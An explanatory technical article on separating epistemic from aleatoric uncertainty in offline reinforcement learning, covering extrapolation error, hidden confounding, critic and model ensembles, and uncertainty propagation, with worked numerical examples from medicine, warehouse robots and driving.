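# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in deployed offline reinforcement learning

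## Offline reinforcement learning and the two kinds of uncertainty

Offline reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that learn a rule for making decisions from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. The record might hold ten years of treatment in an intensive care unit, or the logs of a warehouse robot. After training, an operator applies the rule to new patients or objects. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial whose definitions later papers still use, explains that this approach is useful because learning by trial and error is expensive in robotics and education, and dangerous in driving and medicine.

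In offline reinforcement learning, the rule for choosing actions rests on estimates that nobody has checked by acting on them. An estimate may be wrong because there is too little recorded data, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Even when an estimate of the average is correct, any single outcome still depends on chance, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. The safety of a deployed system depends in large part on not confusing the two.

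### States, rewards and the critic

Reinforcement learning describes a decision problem as a loop. At each step, the decision-maker takes an action (such as giving a dose) based on the current state (such as a patient's vital signs and laboratory results). It then receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened, and a new state follows. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

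What the policy should maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return is random, since the same policy starting from the same state can do well one time and badly the next. Most methods therefore aim to maximize its average. A critic, or Q-function, is a learned estimate Q(s, a) of the average return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

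Training a critic does not require waiting for the end of each episode. The Bellman equation relates the value of an action to the value of what comes next:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Here E stands for an average over chance, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy picks in s′. To train the critic, the algorithm takes one recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), uses the policy to pick a′, computes the target r + γQ(s′, a′) with the current critic, and moves Q(s, a) towards that target. With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a current estimate of 10 for Q(s′, a′), the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Actor-critic methods alternate this update with one that shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated values.

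The target includes the critic's own estimate for (s′, a′), so an error in that estimate passes into the estimate for (s, a), and then into the estimates for states that lead to s.

### Learning from a closed record

In online reinforcement learning, the program acts while it learns, so it usually corrects an overestimate of an action's value soon after the policy tries the action and receives less reward than predicted. An offline algorithm can't make this correction because it learns from a static dataset of transitions and can't add to it. The dataset comes from a behaviour policy, which is whatever made the recorded decisions, such as a physician, an older controller, or a mixture of several. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the trained policy in the classical formulation as a static, final decision rule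 whose performance has to come entirely from the offline data.

If the record never shows a good action or the states it leads to, it may be impossible to discover them. Levine and colleagues say no algorithm can fix this, so they concentrate on a subtler problem. To do better than the behaviour policy, the new policy has to act differently from it, so training requires estimating the results of actions that the record may not contain. Because a neural network returns a number for any input, the critic assigns these actions a value even when no recorded outcome supports it.

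Policy training makes this worse because it searches for actions with high estimated values and so finds those whose values the critic overestimates. *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lockwood and Si, 2022) traces this effect to the fact that the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expectations. For example, if ten actions each have a true value of zero and their estimates have independent errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative, at least one estimate will be positive more than 99.9 percent of the time.

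Errors also grow with the length of the task. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a known result about an easier problem, in which the learner is given the best action for every recorded state and imitates it. Suppose the learned policy errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones, and the task lasts H steps. The best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes then grows as H²ε, since one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the error rate ε no longer holds. If the trainer can also run the learned policy and obtain labels for the states it reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring a constant factor.

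How much of this affects a given deployment depends on coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the states the new policy will meet and the actions it will choose. Ni and colleagues count an action as supported in a state if it makes up more than some small share of the choices recorded there, and a state that never occurs in the dataset has no supported actions. Uncertainty about rewards and next states stays substantial for unsupported actions.

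### Chance and ignorance

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to two notions of probability, as the stable frequency of an event (aleatoric, from the Latin for dice) and as a degree of belief (epistemic, relating to knowledge). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

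Epistemic uncertainty about the return comes from lack of knowledge, and suitable further data would reduce it. For example, the record may contain no case in which a physician gave this dose to a patient in this condition. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that remains, given what the system observes, even when the probabilities are known. For example, thousands of such patients may have received the dose and four in five recovered, with nothing in the chart to show whether the next patient will recover. According to Lockwood and Si, chance can enter through the rewards, the transitions and observations, and the policy's own actions if it picks them at random. They give chess as an example of a game without aleatoric uncertainty and poker as one in which it matters a great deal.

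Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters because in many cases a decision-maker can refuse to decide, wait, or collect the missing information. They are replying to a common Bayesian argument that someone who must decide now needs only the overall probabilities, and that the source of the uncertainty is irrelevant. A program that recommends treatments, for example, can leave a case to the physician, and then it matters whether its uncertainty comes from unpredictable outcomes or from too few records.

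### Splitting the variance

Suppose the dataset is compatible with several models of the world, each with some probability of being the right one. Under a given model M the return has a mean, E[G | M], and a variance, Var(G | M). The law of total variance then says:

Var(G) = E[Var(G | M)] + Var(E[G | M])

The aleatoric part, E[Var(G | M)], is the variance of outcomes under each model, averaged over the models. The epistemic part, Var(E[G | M]), is the variance of the models' mean predictions.

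The proof starts within one model, where the average of G² equals the variance of G plus its squared mean. Averaging over models gives E[G²] = E[Var(G | M)] + E[E[G | M]²]. Subtracting the square of the overall mean from both sides turns the left side into Var(G) and the last term into Var(E[G | M]).

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, use this split for neural networks, where each "model" is one setting of the network's weights. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, apply it to the return in offline reinforcement learning, in problems with few enough states to list. Each model there is a complete table of transition probabilities. The method counts how often each action led from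 each state to each other state, and these counts and a prior define a probability distribution over tables. The method draws many tables and solves linear equations for the exact mean and variance of the return under each. It then averages the variances to get the aleatoric term and takes the variance of the means to get the epistemic term. When the data contain few uses of an action, its transition probabilities are uncertain, so the draws differ and the epistemic term tends to be large.

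The two terms behave as they should at the extremes. Valdettaro and Faisal note that as the data grow without limit, the epistemic variance tends to zero while the aleatoric variance need not. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) checks the opposite extreme for a related decomposition and finds that with no data, all the variance is epistemic. Real systems fall between these extremes, and both terms are then estimates. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that these estimates are sometimes bad in the entropy-based version of the split.

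Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful, for example, when four equally plausible models predict the return of two actions, one familiar from the dataset and the other untried.

| | Familiar action | Untried action |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return under each model | 10, 10, 11, 9 | 2, 8, 14, 20 |
| Average of the four means | 10 | 11 |
| Aleatoric variance | 16 | 4 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.5 | 45 |
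| Total variance | 16.5 | 49 |
| Average minus one epistemic standard deviation | 9.3 | 4.3 |

For the untried action, the predictions deviate from their average of 11 by −9, −3, 3 and 9. The squares add up to 180, and dividing by four gives a variance of 45. For the familiar action, the squares add up to 2, which gives 0.5.

A system that chooses the action with the higher average picks the untried one, 11 against 10. A system that tries to be careful by choosing the lower aleatoric variance also picks it, 4 against 16. Each of the four models predicts fairly steady outcomes for the untried action, but their predicted averages span 18 points. Subtracting one epistemic standard deviation from each average, a simple form of pessimism, reverses the preference: the untried action scores about 4.3 (11 − 6.7) and the other about 9.3 (10 − 0.7). The system should subtract the standard deviation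 rather than the variance because, as Depeweg and colleagues point out, variance is in squared units and its square root is in the original units.

Comparing total variances would also have favoured the familiar action here, but only because of the numbers chosen. If the familiar action's outcome variance were 60 instead of 16, its total variance would be 60.5, above the untried action's 49, although nobody would know any less about it.

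The example divides by four because it treats the four models as the complete list of possibilities. Valdettaro and Faisal treat their models as a sample from a larger set and divide by one less than the number of models, which here would give epistemic variances of about 0.67 and 60. The ranking stays the same, and with hundreds of models the difference is negligible.

Whether the reversal is justified depends on whether the four models are equally plausible. If they are, Bayesian decision theory, which Valdettaro and Faisal adopt for their main objective, recommends the untried action because it has the highest average over the models. But for an action without records, the claim of equal plausibility comes from the modeller's prior assumptions, and a search for high averages will favour actions for which those assumptions are too optimistic. Valdettaro and Faisal themselves add a conservative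 model of the dynamics when they move from small test problems to treatment records from intensive care.

### What the system observes, and what the dataset can still teach

The aleatoric variance of 16 may be due to a variable missing from the charts rather than to chance. Suppose the familiar action yields a return of 14 for patients with a certain enzyme and 6 for patients without it, and half of all patients have the enzyme. If nobody records the enzyme, the returns have a mean of 10 and a variance of 16, and collecting more charts of the same kind will not reduce that variance. Once a laboratory measures the enzyme, the variance within each group is zero.

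Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the general point with a classification problem in which two overlapping classes separate cleanly once the learner sees a second feature. They conclude that both kinds of uncertainty depend on the setting, including the choice of what to observe. A richer description also needs more data to fit. In the enzyme example, each group has only about half the records, so epistemic uncertainty goes up as aleatoric uncertainty goes down. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, which is about risk in engineering, Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise.

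An unrecorded variable is a bigger problem if it also influenced the recorded decisions. Suppose physicians give a drug only to patients who look robust, but do not record how patients look. Every treated patient in the data has a return of 14, and every untreated patient has a return of 6. The drug may raise any patient's return from 6 to 14, or it may do nothing, with robust patients reaching 14 and frail ones 6 regardless of treatment. Both explanations fit every chart, and more charts of the same kind would not distinguish them. If half of all patients are robust, treating everyone would yield an average return of 14 under the first explanation and 10 under the second.

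In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) call this ambiguity delphic uncertainty and add it as a third term in the variance decomposition. It is the variance between "worlds" that reproduce the data equally well but assign different values to a new policy. It remains even with unlimited data and a fully deterministic environment. This is a problem for a deployed system because models that all omit the hidden variable can agree closely with one another and all be wrong.

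Even ordinary epistemic uncertainty is reducible only in principle. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines the reducible part in terms of the new observations someone would gather and how they would gather them. A closed dataset provides no new observations, so the uncertainty can't be reduced. The procedure for gathering data also matters. If a hospital adds ten more years of charts under the same protocol, it will learn more about the doses it already uses but almost nothing about the ones it never gives.

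Further computation does not replace the missing records either. A modeller can make the epistemic term smaller by considering fewer models, for example by assuming that the response to a dose follows a straight line. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show how more restrictive assumptions shrink the range of possible predictions. The smaller term reflects real knowledge if the assumption is true, but if it is false, the modeller knows no more about the response than before.

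Ni and colleagues argue that offline training should produce policies that can still choose uncertain actions, so that interaction after deployment can resolve the uncertainty. This makes sense where a failed attempt has minor consequences. For a policy that does not learn after deployment, the epistemic variance of 45 in the example remains 45 unless someone tries the action, or finds records from a place that did, and retrains the policy.

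## Working out which uncertainty a deployment must detect

An offline-trained policy picks the actions that its critic rates highest, but some of those ratings are for actions that never appear in the dataset. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) gave the name extrapolation error to the unrealistic values that a critic assigns to unseen state-action pairs. Training steers the policy towards actions whose values are overestimated, which is the main reason an offline deployment needs an epistemic signal.

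### How a missing record becomes an overestimate

If ten untried actions each have a true value of 0, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.54 on average. With 100 actions, it will be about 2.51. The errors average zero, but a policy that picks the highest estimate also picks the most favourable error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *GEM* of this effect in deployed systems that generate many candidate actions and execute the one with the highest score. More computing time lets such a system compare more candidates, which makes it more likely to choose an action that the data barely support and the critic overrates.

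The error then moves backwards through bootstrapping, the use of the critic's own estimate for the next state in the training target. If the next state offers ten such actions and the discount factor is 0.99, the target is too high by 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52 on average. If the next update builds on that inflated value and selects among ten fresh errors, the bias grows to 0.99 × (1.52 + 1.54) = 3.03. Each further update replaces the bias b with

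0.99 × (b + 1.54)

The bias is about 97 after 100 updates and approaches 0.99 × 1.54 / 0.01, or about 152. The true values are still 0.

The calculation makes the simplifying assumptions that errors are independent, that new ones of the same size are drawn at every update, and that only untried actions are available in every state. A real network's errors are correlated because similar inputs get similar outputs, and an error that all ten estimates share does not affect the choice between them. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected maximum halves to 0.77 and the limit falls to about 76. A discount factor of 0.9 reduces the original limit further, to about 14. However, a real critic's errors may grow with its estimates, so the estimates can also diverge.

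Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, give a general bound. Let ζₖ be the total error after k updates and δₖ the error that update k itself introduces. Then:

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

Training reduces δ directly only for the states and actions in the dataset. The second term adds errors from other states and actions. In a small grid world, Kumar and colleagues used data from a policy that mostly walks to the bottom-right corner, although the task is to reach the bottom-left. Standard updates spread large errors from rarely visited squares to squares that the data cover well.

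Counting the records for an action is not enough to measure epistemic uncertainty, because a well-recorded action may lead, several steps later, to a choice whose value the critic estimates poorly. With a discount factor of 0.99, an overestimate of 50 adds about 47.5 to the estimated value of an action five steps earlier, if that action always leads to that choice.

Aleatoric uncertainty in the transitions makes epistemic uncertainty slower to remove. For problems with few enough states to list, Fujimoto and colleagues split the extrapolation error into two parts: the mismatch between recorded and true transition probabilities, weighted by value, and the discounted error at the states that follow. A single record removes the mismatch if an action always has the same result, but an exact match may take infinitely many records if its results vary.

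### The experiments that established the problem

Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, without letting it interact with its environment, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. They used three sources of data:

- everything that another DDPG agent had experienced in a million steps of training, with strong random noise in its actions to add variety
- the growing record of an online agent that trained at the same time
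- a million steps by a trained expert

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that supplied the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. When trained on the expert's data, it soon chose actions that the expert would not have taken, because the critic overestimated their value.

The second case was the most surprising because the gap appeared in every trial even though both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) made the comparison stricter by training an active and a passive agent, with independently initialised networks, on identical batches in the same order. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) reports that the passive agent still tends to do worse. Only the active agent's mistakes influence which data arrive next.

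Kumar and colleagues tested whether more data would help. They trained a different actor-critic algorithm on expert data from a simulated running robot. The resulting policy had negative returns while its critic predicted enormous positive ones, and enlarging the dataset did not fix this. One likely reason is that more expert data mostly repeats the expert's actions and adds little information about the alternatives.

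An ordinary algorithm often did well on data from a policy that acted at random but failed on data from a near-optimal policy. Random behaviour covers every action, so this result fits the explanation that actions missing from the data cause most of the damage. However, varied data does not guarantee success, because value estimates still became unstable on the noisy dataset that Fujimoto and colleagues designed for broad coverage. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar weakness in Atari games, where existing algorithms trained on data from a single behaviour policy did worse than that policy.

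Researchers discovered these overestimates because they could run each policy in a simulator and compare its actual return with the predicted one. A hospital that trains a policy on its own charts has no such return to check the prediction against. Later algorithms limit the overestimation during training, but an operator still needs to know which of a particular critic's estimates are poorly supported by the data.

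### Why online learners can seek out uncertainty

An online learner corrects its overestimates by trying the actions it has overestimated. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the initial error may even help, because it leads the policy to collect data where knowledge is lacking.

Some exploration methods do this deliberately by adding a bonus for epistemic uncertainty to an action's estimated value. In the earlier four-model example, adding one epistemic standard deviation instead of subtracting it would give the untried action a score of 17.7 and the familiar one 10.7.

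*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two uses of uncertainty on a choice between two slot machines. Machine A pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the dataset contains only plays of A. An ensemble of models disagreed about ten times as much over machine B's average payout as over A's. No machine that pays 1 or 0 can be less predictable than A, so the greater disagreement over B reflected missing data rather than chance.

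With a large enough penalty on disagreement, the trained policy always played A. A policy trained without the penalty, and with a memory of its results so far, tried B during the 100 test plays and then settled on the better machine. Compared with always playing A, this lowered its reward a little when B was worse and raised it by clearly more when B was better.

A policy that keeps no memory and receives no further training cannot learn from the actions it tries, so high epistemic uncertainty about an action is a reason for it to choose another or hand over control.

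### Four hazards and the signals that could respond

Missing actions are only one way for a deployment to go wrong. Ni and colleagues, in their position paper on adaptive policies, separate the effects of incomplete data from those of changes in the environment after data collection. Incomplete data can lack actions or whole states, so this distinction gives three hazards. Chance is a fourth, even where the data are plentiful. The table illustrates all four with a warehouse robot.

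| Hazard | Example | Signal that could respond | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action missing from the data | Lifting a familiar crate by its lid | Epistemic uncertainty about that action | Before the action |
| Unfamiliar state | A crate of a shape that the records do not contain | Epistemic uncertainty, or distance from the recorded states | When the robot observes the crate |
| Changed environment | A worn gripper that slips under familiar loads | Error in predicting the next state | After an action |
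| Rare bad outcome in familiar conditions | One ordinary-looking crate in a thousand breaks | Aleatoric uncertainty, especially the worst outcomes | Before the action |

A large dataset can still lack examples of some actions in some states. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of an operator who decides at each step whether to keep running a deteriorating machine or replace it. If the operator is cautious and replaces machines early, even millions of decisions may include no case of keeping a moderately worn machine running.

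The dataset contains the moderately worn state, so a detector that uses only the state as input would miss the problem. It has to use the action as well. If the new policy does keep the machine running, an action missing from the dataset for that state, the machine soon reaches degrees of wear that the dataset does not contain either.

A policy's own small errors can also lead it into unfamiliar states. Ni and colleagues point out that conservative training rarely covers these states explicitly, which can leave the policy brittle in them. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) formally requires epistemic uncertainty to be greater in test environments that are very different from the training environments. Methods can be judged against this requirement, which an ensemble does not automatically meet.

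*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) lists mechanical wear, weather and the behaviour of other actors among the reasons an environment may change after deployment. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) treats such a change in the transition probabilities as a separate problem from reaching a state that training covered too thinly. The difference matters because the states may look entirely normal at first after the transition probabilities change.

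Ensemble disagreement can stay low in this situation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes a version in which several models predict the next state from the current state and action, and the score is the variance of their predictions. The formula does not use the next state that actually occurs.

Suppose three models predict that a command will move the robot 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 centimetres, but a worn wheel makes it move only 6. The models' disagreement, measured by the standard deviation of their predictions, is 0.08 centimetres, the same as before the wear, although even the closest prediction is off by 3.9 centimetres. Disagreement will rise only if the wear also takes the robot into unfamiliar states.

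Another detector in the benchmark uses the observed next state. Each model samples several possible next states from its learned distribution, and the score is the squared distance between the observed state and the nearest sample. The score allows for chance variation, since an outcome common in the training data will usually lie close to one of the samples.

Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing. Several identified corrupted observations and switches to a different regime with high accuracy, but delayed observations and changes that depended on the action were hard to detect. The results cover one policy in one environment. A change in what counts as success, which Ni and colleagues also mention, would not show up in next-state predictions.

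Suppose a treatment has a return of 10 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −90 in the remaining case. Its average return is 9.9. With 100,000 records, the standard error of the estimated average is about 0.01, so epistemic uncertainty about the average is close to zero. A fallback triggered by epistemic uncertainty would not stop this treatment.

The distribution of outcomes does show the danger. The average return over the worst 1 percent of cases, the conditional value at risk at that level, is 0. If a supposedly epistemic signal rose here, it would be measuring chance, and collecting more charts would barely help. Chenreddy and Delage note that ensembles often mix the two kinds of uncertainty in this way.

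The rarer a bad outcome is, the more data it takes to make a situation familiar. If the outcome occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, there is an 82 percent probability that 200 records contain no example of it. Models trained on 200 identical returns of 10 may all predict 10 with no spread, so both the disagreement between models and the spread each model predicts would be low. But 200 good results in a row are compatible with a bad outcome in up to about 1.5 percent of cases, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This uncertainty about how often the bad outcome occurs is epistemic, even though the models agree on the average return.

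### Hazards that the reward leaves out

A critic predicts the sum of future rewards, so its uncertainty is about that sum. Suppose the warehouse robot receives a reward for each delivered crate and a small penalty for energy use, but no penalty for driving within centimetres of a person. If the dataset contains thousands of such close passes, the critics in an ensemble can all predict high returns from them. The predictions would be correct and the low epistemic signal would be accurate, but neither would measure the risk of injury.

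Removing extrapolation error would not help detect injuries that the reward function ignores. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, a policy that stays within the recorded transitions has zero extrapolation error for every reward function, including those that ignore injuries. The aleatoric spread of returns also misses these injuries, because an injury that does not change the reward does not change the return.

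The operator therefore has to define the hazardous behaviour, label it in the records and estimate its probability separately from the return. That estimate has its own epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If the sensors never recorded where people were, the operator cannot label the behaviour and must first collect different data.

### Causes that the records leave out

An unrecorded cause can bias the critic's estimates even when the reward is complete. Pace and colleagues give road conditions as an example from driving. Suppose half of all trips encounter ice, which human drivers notice but the car's sensors and logs don't record. Driving fast has a return of 10 on a dry road and −20 on ice, while driving slowly always has a return of 5. Human drivers go fast on nine in ten dry trips and on one in ten icy trips.

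Nine in ten of the fast trips in the log were therefore on dry roads, so the average return of a fast trip in the log is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. Every critic that fits the log well will rate driving fast above driving slowly, 7 against 5, and after a million trips the critics' estimates will hardly differ. But a policy that cannot detect ice and always drives fast will encounter ice on half its trips, so its average return will be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5.

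The aleatoric estimate is also wrong. In the log, one fast trip in ten ends badly, but under the new policy one in two does. A detector that scores each transition separately may not flag the change, because the log already contains fast trips that end badly. Detecting it would require comparing frequencies over many trips.

As in the earlier drug example, we can't tell the cause from the log. The log would look the same if there were no ice and one fast trip in ten went wrong by pure chance. In that case, driving fast really would be worth 7.

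To estimate this delphic uncertainty, Pace and colleagues train several models that each contain a hidden variable. The models fit the same data but differ in their prior assumptions and architectures, and the estimate is the variance of the values they assign to the new policy. High variance suggests possible confounding. Low variance is weaker evidence of its absence, because the method trains only some of the models that could explain the data and may leave out the relevant one. An operator should also ask the drivers or physicians what they took into account that the log does not contain.

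## Estimating epistemic uncertainty in value estimates

A measure of epistemic uncertainty in a critic's value estimate should be small where the data determine the value and large elsewhere. The most common method is to train several networks and compute how much their predictions differ.

### Ensembles of critics

A critic ensemble consists of N critics that start from different random weights and train on the same dataset. For recorded actions, training pulls all the predictions towards similar targets. Nothing pulls them together for an action that the dataset lacks, so there the predictions still depend on the starting weights. The usual signal is their standard deviation around their average m:

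σ(s, a) = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − m(s, a))²]

*Robust Bandwidth Estimation for Real-Time Communication with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this signal in a system that sets the bitrate of video calls. The system runs ten critics, divides σ by |m|, and rejects an action if the ratio exceeds 0.4. The networks take up 30 megabytes and run in about a millisecond, so an ensemble of small critics needs little enough memory and compute for live control.

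Dividing σ by m makes the signal independent of the units of reward, but it still depends on where the designer sets zero reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every value in a task that never ends. A prediction of 10 with a σ of 5 becomes 110 while σ stays at 5, so the ratio drops from 0.5 to about 0.05 even though the epistemic uncertainty is the same.

Many algorithms skip σ and use the lowest of the N predictions. If the predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest is on average about

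E[min] ≈ m − kσ, with k = Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The table shows the formula's results for the two actions from the earlier four-model example, assuming their averages and standard deviations came from N critics.

| Critics (N) | k | Familiar action (m = 10, σ = 0.7) | Untried action (m = 11, σ = 6.7) |
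|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 9.6 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 8.9 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 8.4 | −4.1 |
| 500 | 3.03 | 7.9 | −9.3 |

Adding critics increases pessimism slowly. Going from 10 critics to 500 does not quite double k, which would take about 670. A designer can get roughly the same average penalty with 10 critics as with 500 by subtracting 3σ explicitly, but the estimate of σ then has a standard error of about 24 percent, compared with 3 percent for 500 critics.

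*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) tested how well taking the minimum of the critics' value estimates works on its own. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, uses the lower estimate from two critics, and the paper's SAC-N uses the lowest from N critics. SAC-N beat earlier offline methods on various simulated robots, but it needed 200 to 500 critics on data from the one-legged Hopper. With ten critics and data from a running robot, predictions varied more across the critics for random actions than for recorded ones throughout training. That is an easy test, since a trained policy usually chooses actions much closer to the data than random actions are.

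An and colleagues traced the problem on Hopper to actions close to the data. Suppose all critics agree on the value of a recorded dose, and each predicts that value changes linearly around it. Their disagreement, σ, at a distance d from that dose is then d times the standard deviation of their slopes. If three critics have slopes of 1, 3 and 5, σ at a distance of 2 is about 3.3. If all three slopes are 3, σ is 0, but the predicted value still rises by 6, so training moves the policy toward the higher dose.

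EDAC adds a training term that makes the critics' slopes differ more, and it needed fewer than 50 critics on Hopper. The designer chooses the strength of that term, so part of the resulting disagreement between critics reflects that choice rather than the data.

Outside the data, the same networks extrapolate both σ and the values. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce the resulting error by using the density of the data to limit which unrecorded actions they sample in training.

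### Ensembles of environment models

Another option is to train several models to predict the next state, each outputting a mean and standard deviation for that state. The models train on recorded next states, so their errors do not carry over into later training targets as a critic's do. This method requires an extra training stage, and the models must make a prediction at every step of the simulated experience used to train the policy.

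Koprulu, Djeumou and Topcu (2025), in *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Uncertainty-Aware, Offline RL*, list three common ways to turn such an ensemble into a score:

- the largest standard deviation that any model predicts
- the largest difference between two models' predictions
- the variance of the models' log-likelihoods

They describe the largest predicted standard deviation as an aleatoric measure. It would flag a fair coin after a million recorded flips.

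Even a score that isolates epistemic uncertainty measures uncertainty about the next state, while the policy's choice depends on the return. Suppose two models predict that a warehouse robot will stop at points one centimetre apart. In the middle of the floor, both points have a value of 50, so the disagreement does not matter. At the edge of a loading dock, one point has a value of 50, but the robot falls from the other, which has a value of −100. The same one-centimetre disagreement now gives the value a standard deviation of 75. The score can also miss uncertainty further ahead, because the models may agree perfectly on the next metre of a route that leads to an aisle no record covers.

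MOPO, a widely used method from 2020, subtracts a multiple of the one-step score from each reward. A later method, MOBILE, compares the models in units of value. It penalises an action when the models lead to inconsistent Bellman estimates, which include the value of the predicted next state. Koprulu and colleagues compare both methods on twelve datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, MOBILE averages 80.0 and MOPO 49.4. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the benefit of using units of value alone. MOBILE's penalty also relies on a critic's estimate of the next state's value, and that estimate may have little support in the data.

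### Carrying uncertainty through later steps

For an action with only one possible next state, the Bellman equation adds the estimated reward to γ times the estimated later value. When the errors in the two parts are independent, their variances add, and multiplying an estimate by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The general form is the uncertainty Bellman equation:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² E[u(s′, a′)]

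Here u is the epistemic variance of the value, and ν is the local part that comes from uncertainty about this action's own reward and transition. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue et al., 2017) introduced the equation for online exploration, but an offline method can use u as a penalty.

O'Donoghue and colleagues use a simple example to show why the equation uses variances. One action gives a single noisy reward. The other starts a chain of H steps, each with a reward that has 1/H of that variance. After the same number of trials, the values of both actions are equally uncertain. Suppose that H is 100, there is no discounting, and the epistemic variance of each action's value is 1. Each step of the chain then contributes a variance of 0.01, and the hundred contributions add up to 1. A method that adds up standard deviations gets a total standard deviation of 100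 × 0.1 = 10 instead of 1, which is too large by a factor of √H.

MOPO subtracts an uncertainty score from each reward, so the scores add up along a trajectory. When the score is a standard deviation, the total penalty is a sum of standard deviations, which makes long trajectories look worse than short ones with the same real uncertainty.

This conclusion depends on the errors being independent. If one wrong assumption makes the model overestimate all hundred rewards by 0.1, the total error is 10, but summing the variances gives a standard deviation of only 1. If a neural network's estimate is wrong for one step of an unfamiliar route, its estimates for similar later steps may well be wrong in the same direction.

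The equation also needs a value for ν. In problems with few states, this value comes from the number of records, as in the chain. According to *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), O'Donoghue and colleagues' method handles larger problems by replacing the number of records with a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the learner has met something similar.

A critic ensemble can propagate uncertainty through time without a separate equation if each critic learns from its own estimates, so that critic i trains on the target r + γQᵢ(s′, a′). Suppose an action that appears often in the dataset always leads to a state where the policy picks an action that never appears there, which four critics value at 2, 8, 14 and 20. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.9, they learn values of 1.8, 7.2, 12.6 and 18 for the first action. The standard deviation of these values, 6.0,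 correctly reflects that the first action's value depends on a poorly supported estimate.

SAC-N instead trains all its critics on one shared target, built from the lowest estimate. In the example, all four learn 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so σ is 0. The value is pessimistic, but an operator who looks at the critics' disagreement sees no uncertainty. The critics in Kai and colleagues' video-call system also share a target, which comes from a single separate value network. Their disagreement can still indicate an unfamiliar action in the current state, but may not indicate one several steps later.

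*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) identifies shared targets as a reason ensembles misstate uncertainty. Sharing targets can even make some value estimates too high. Suppose the critics extrapolate linearly from recorded doses of 1 and 2 to an unrecorded dose of 3, so that Q(3) = 2Q(2) − Q(1). If uncertainty about later steps lowers the shared target for dose 1 by 5 and leaves the target for dose 2 unchanged, the estimate for dose 3 rises by 5.

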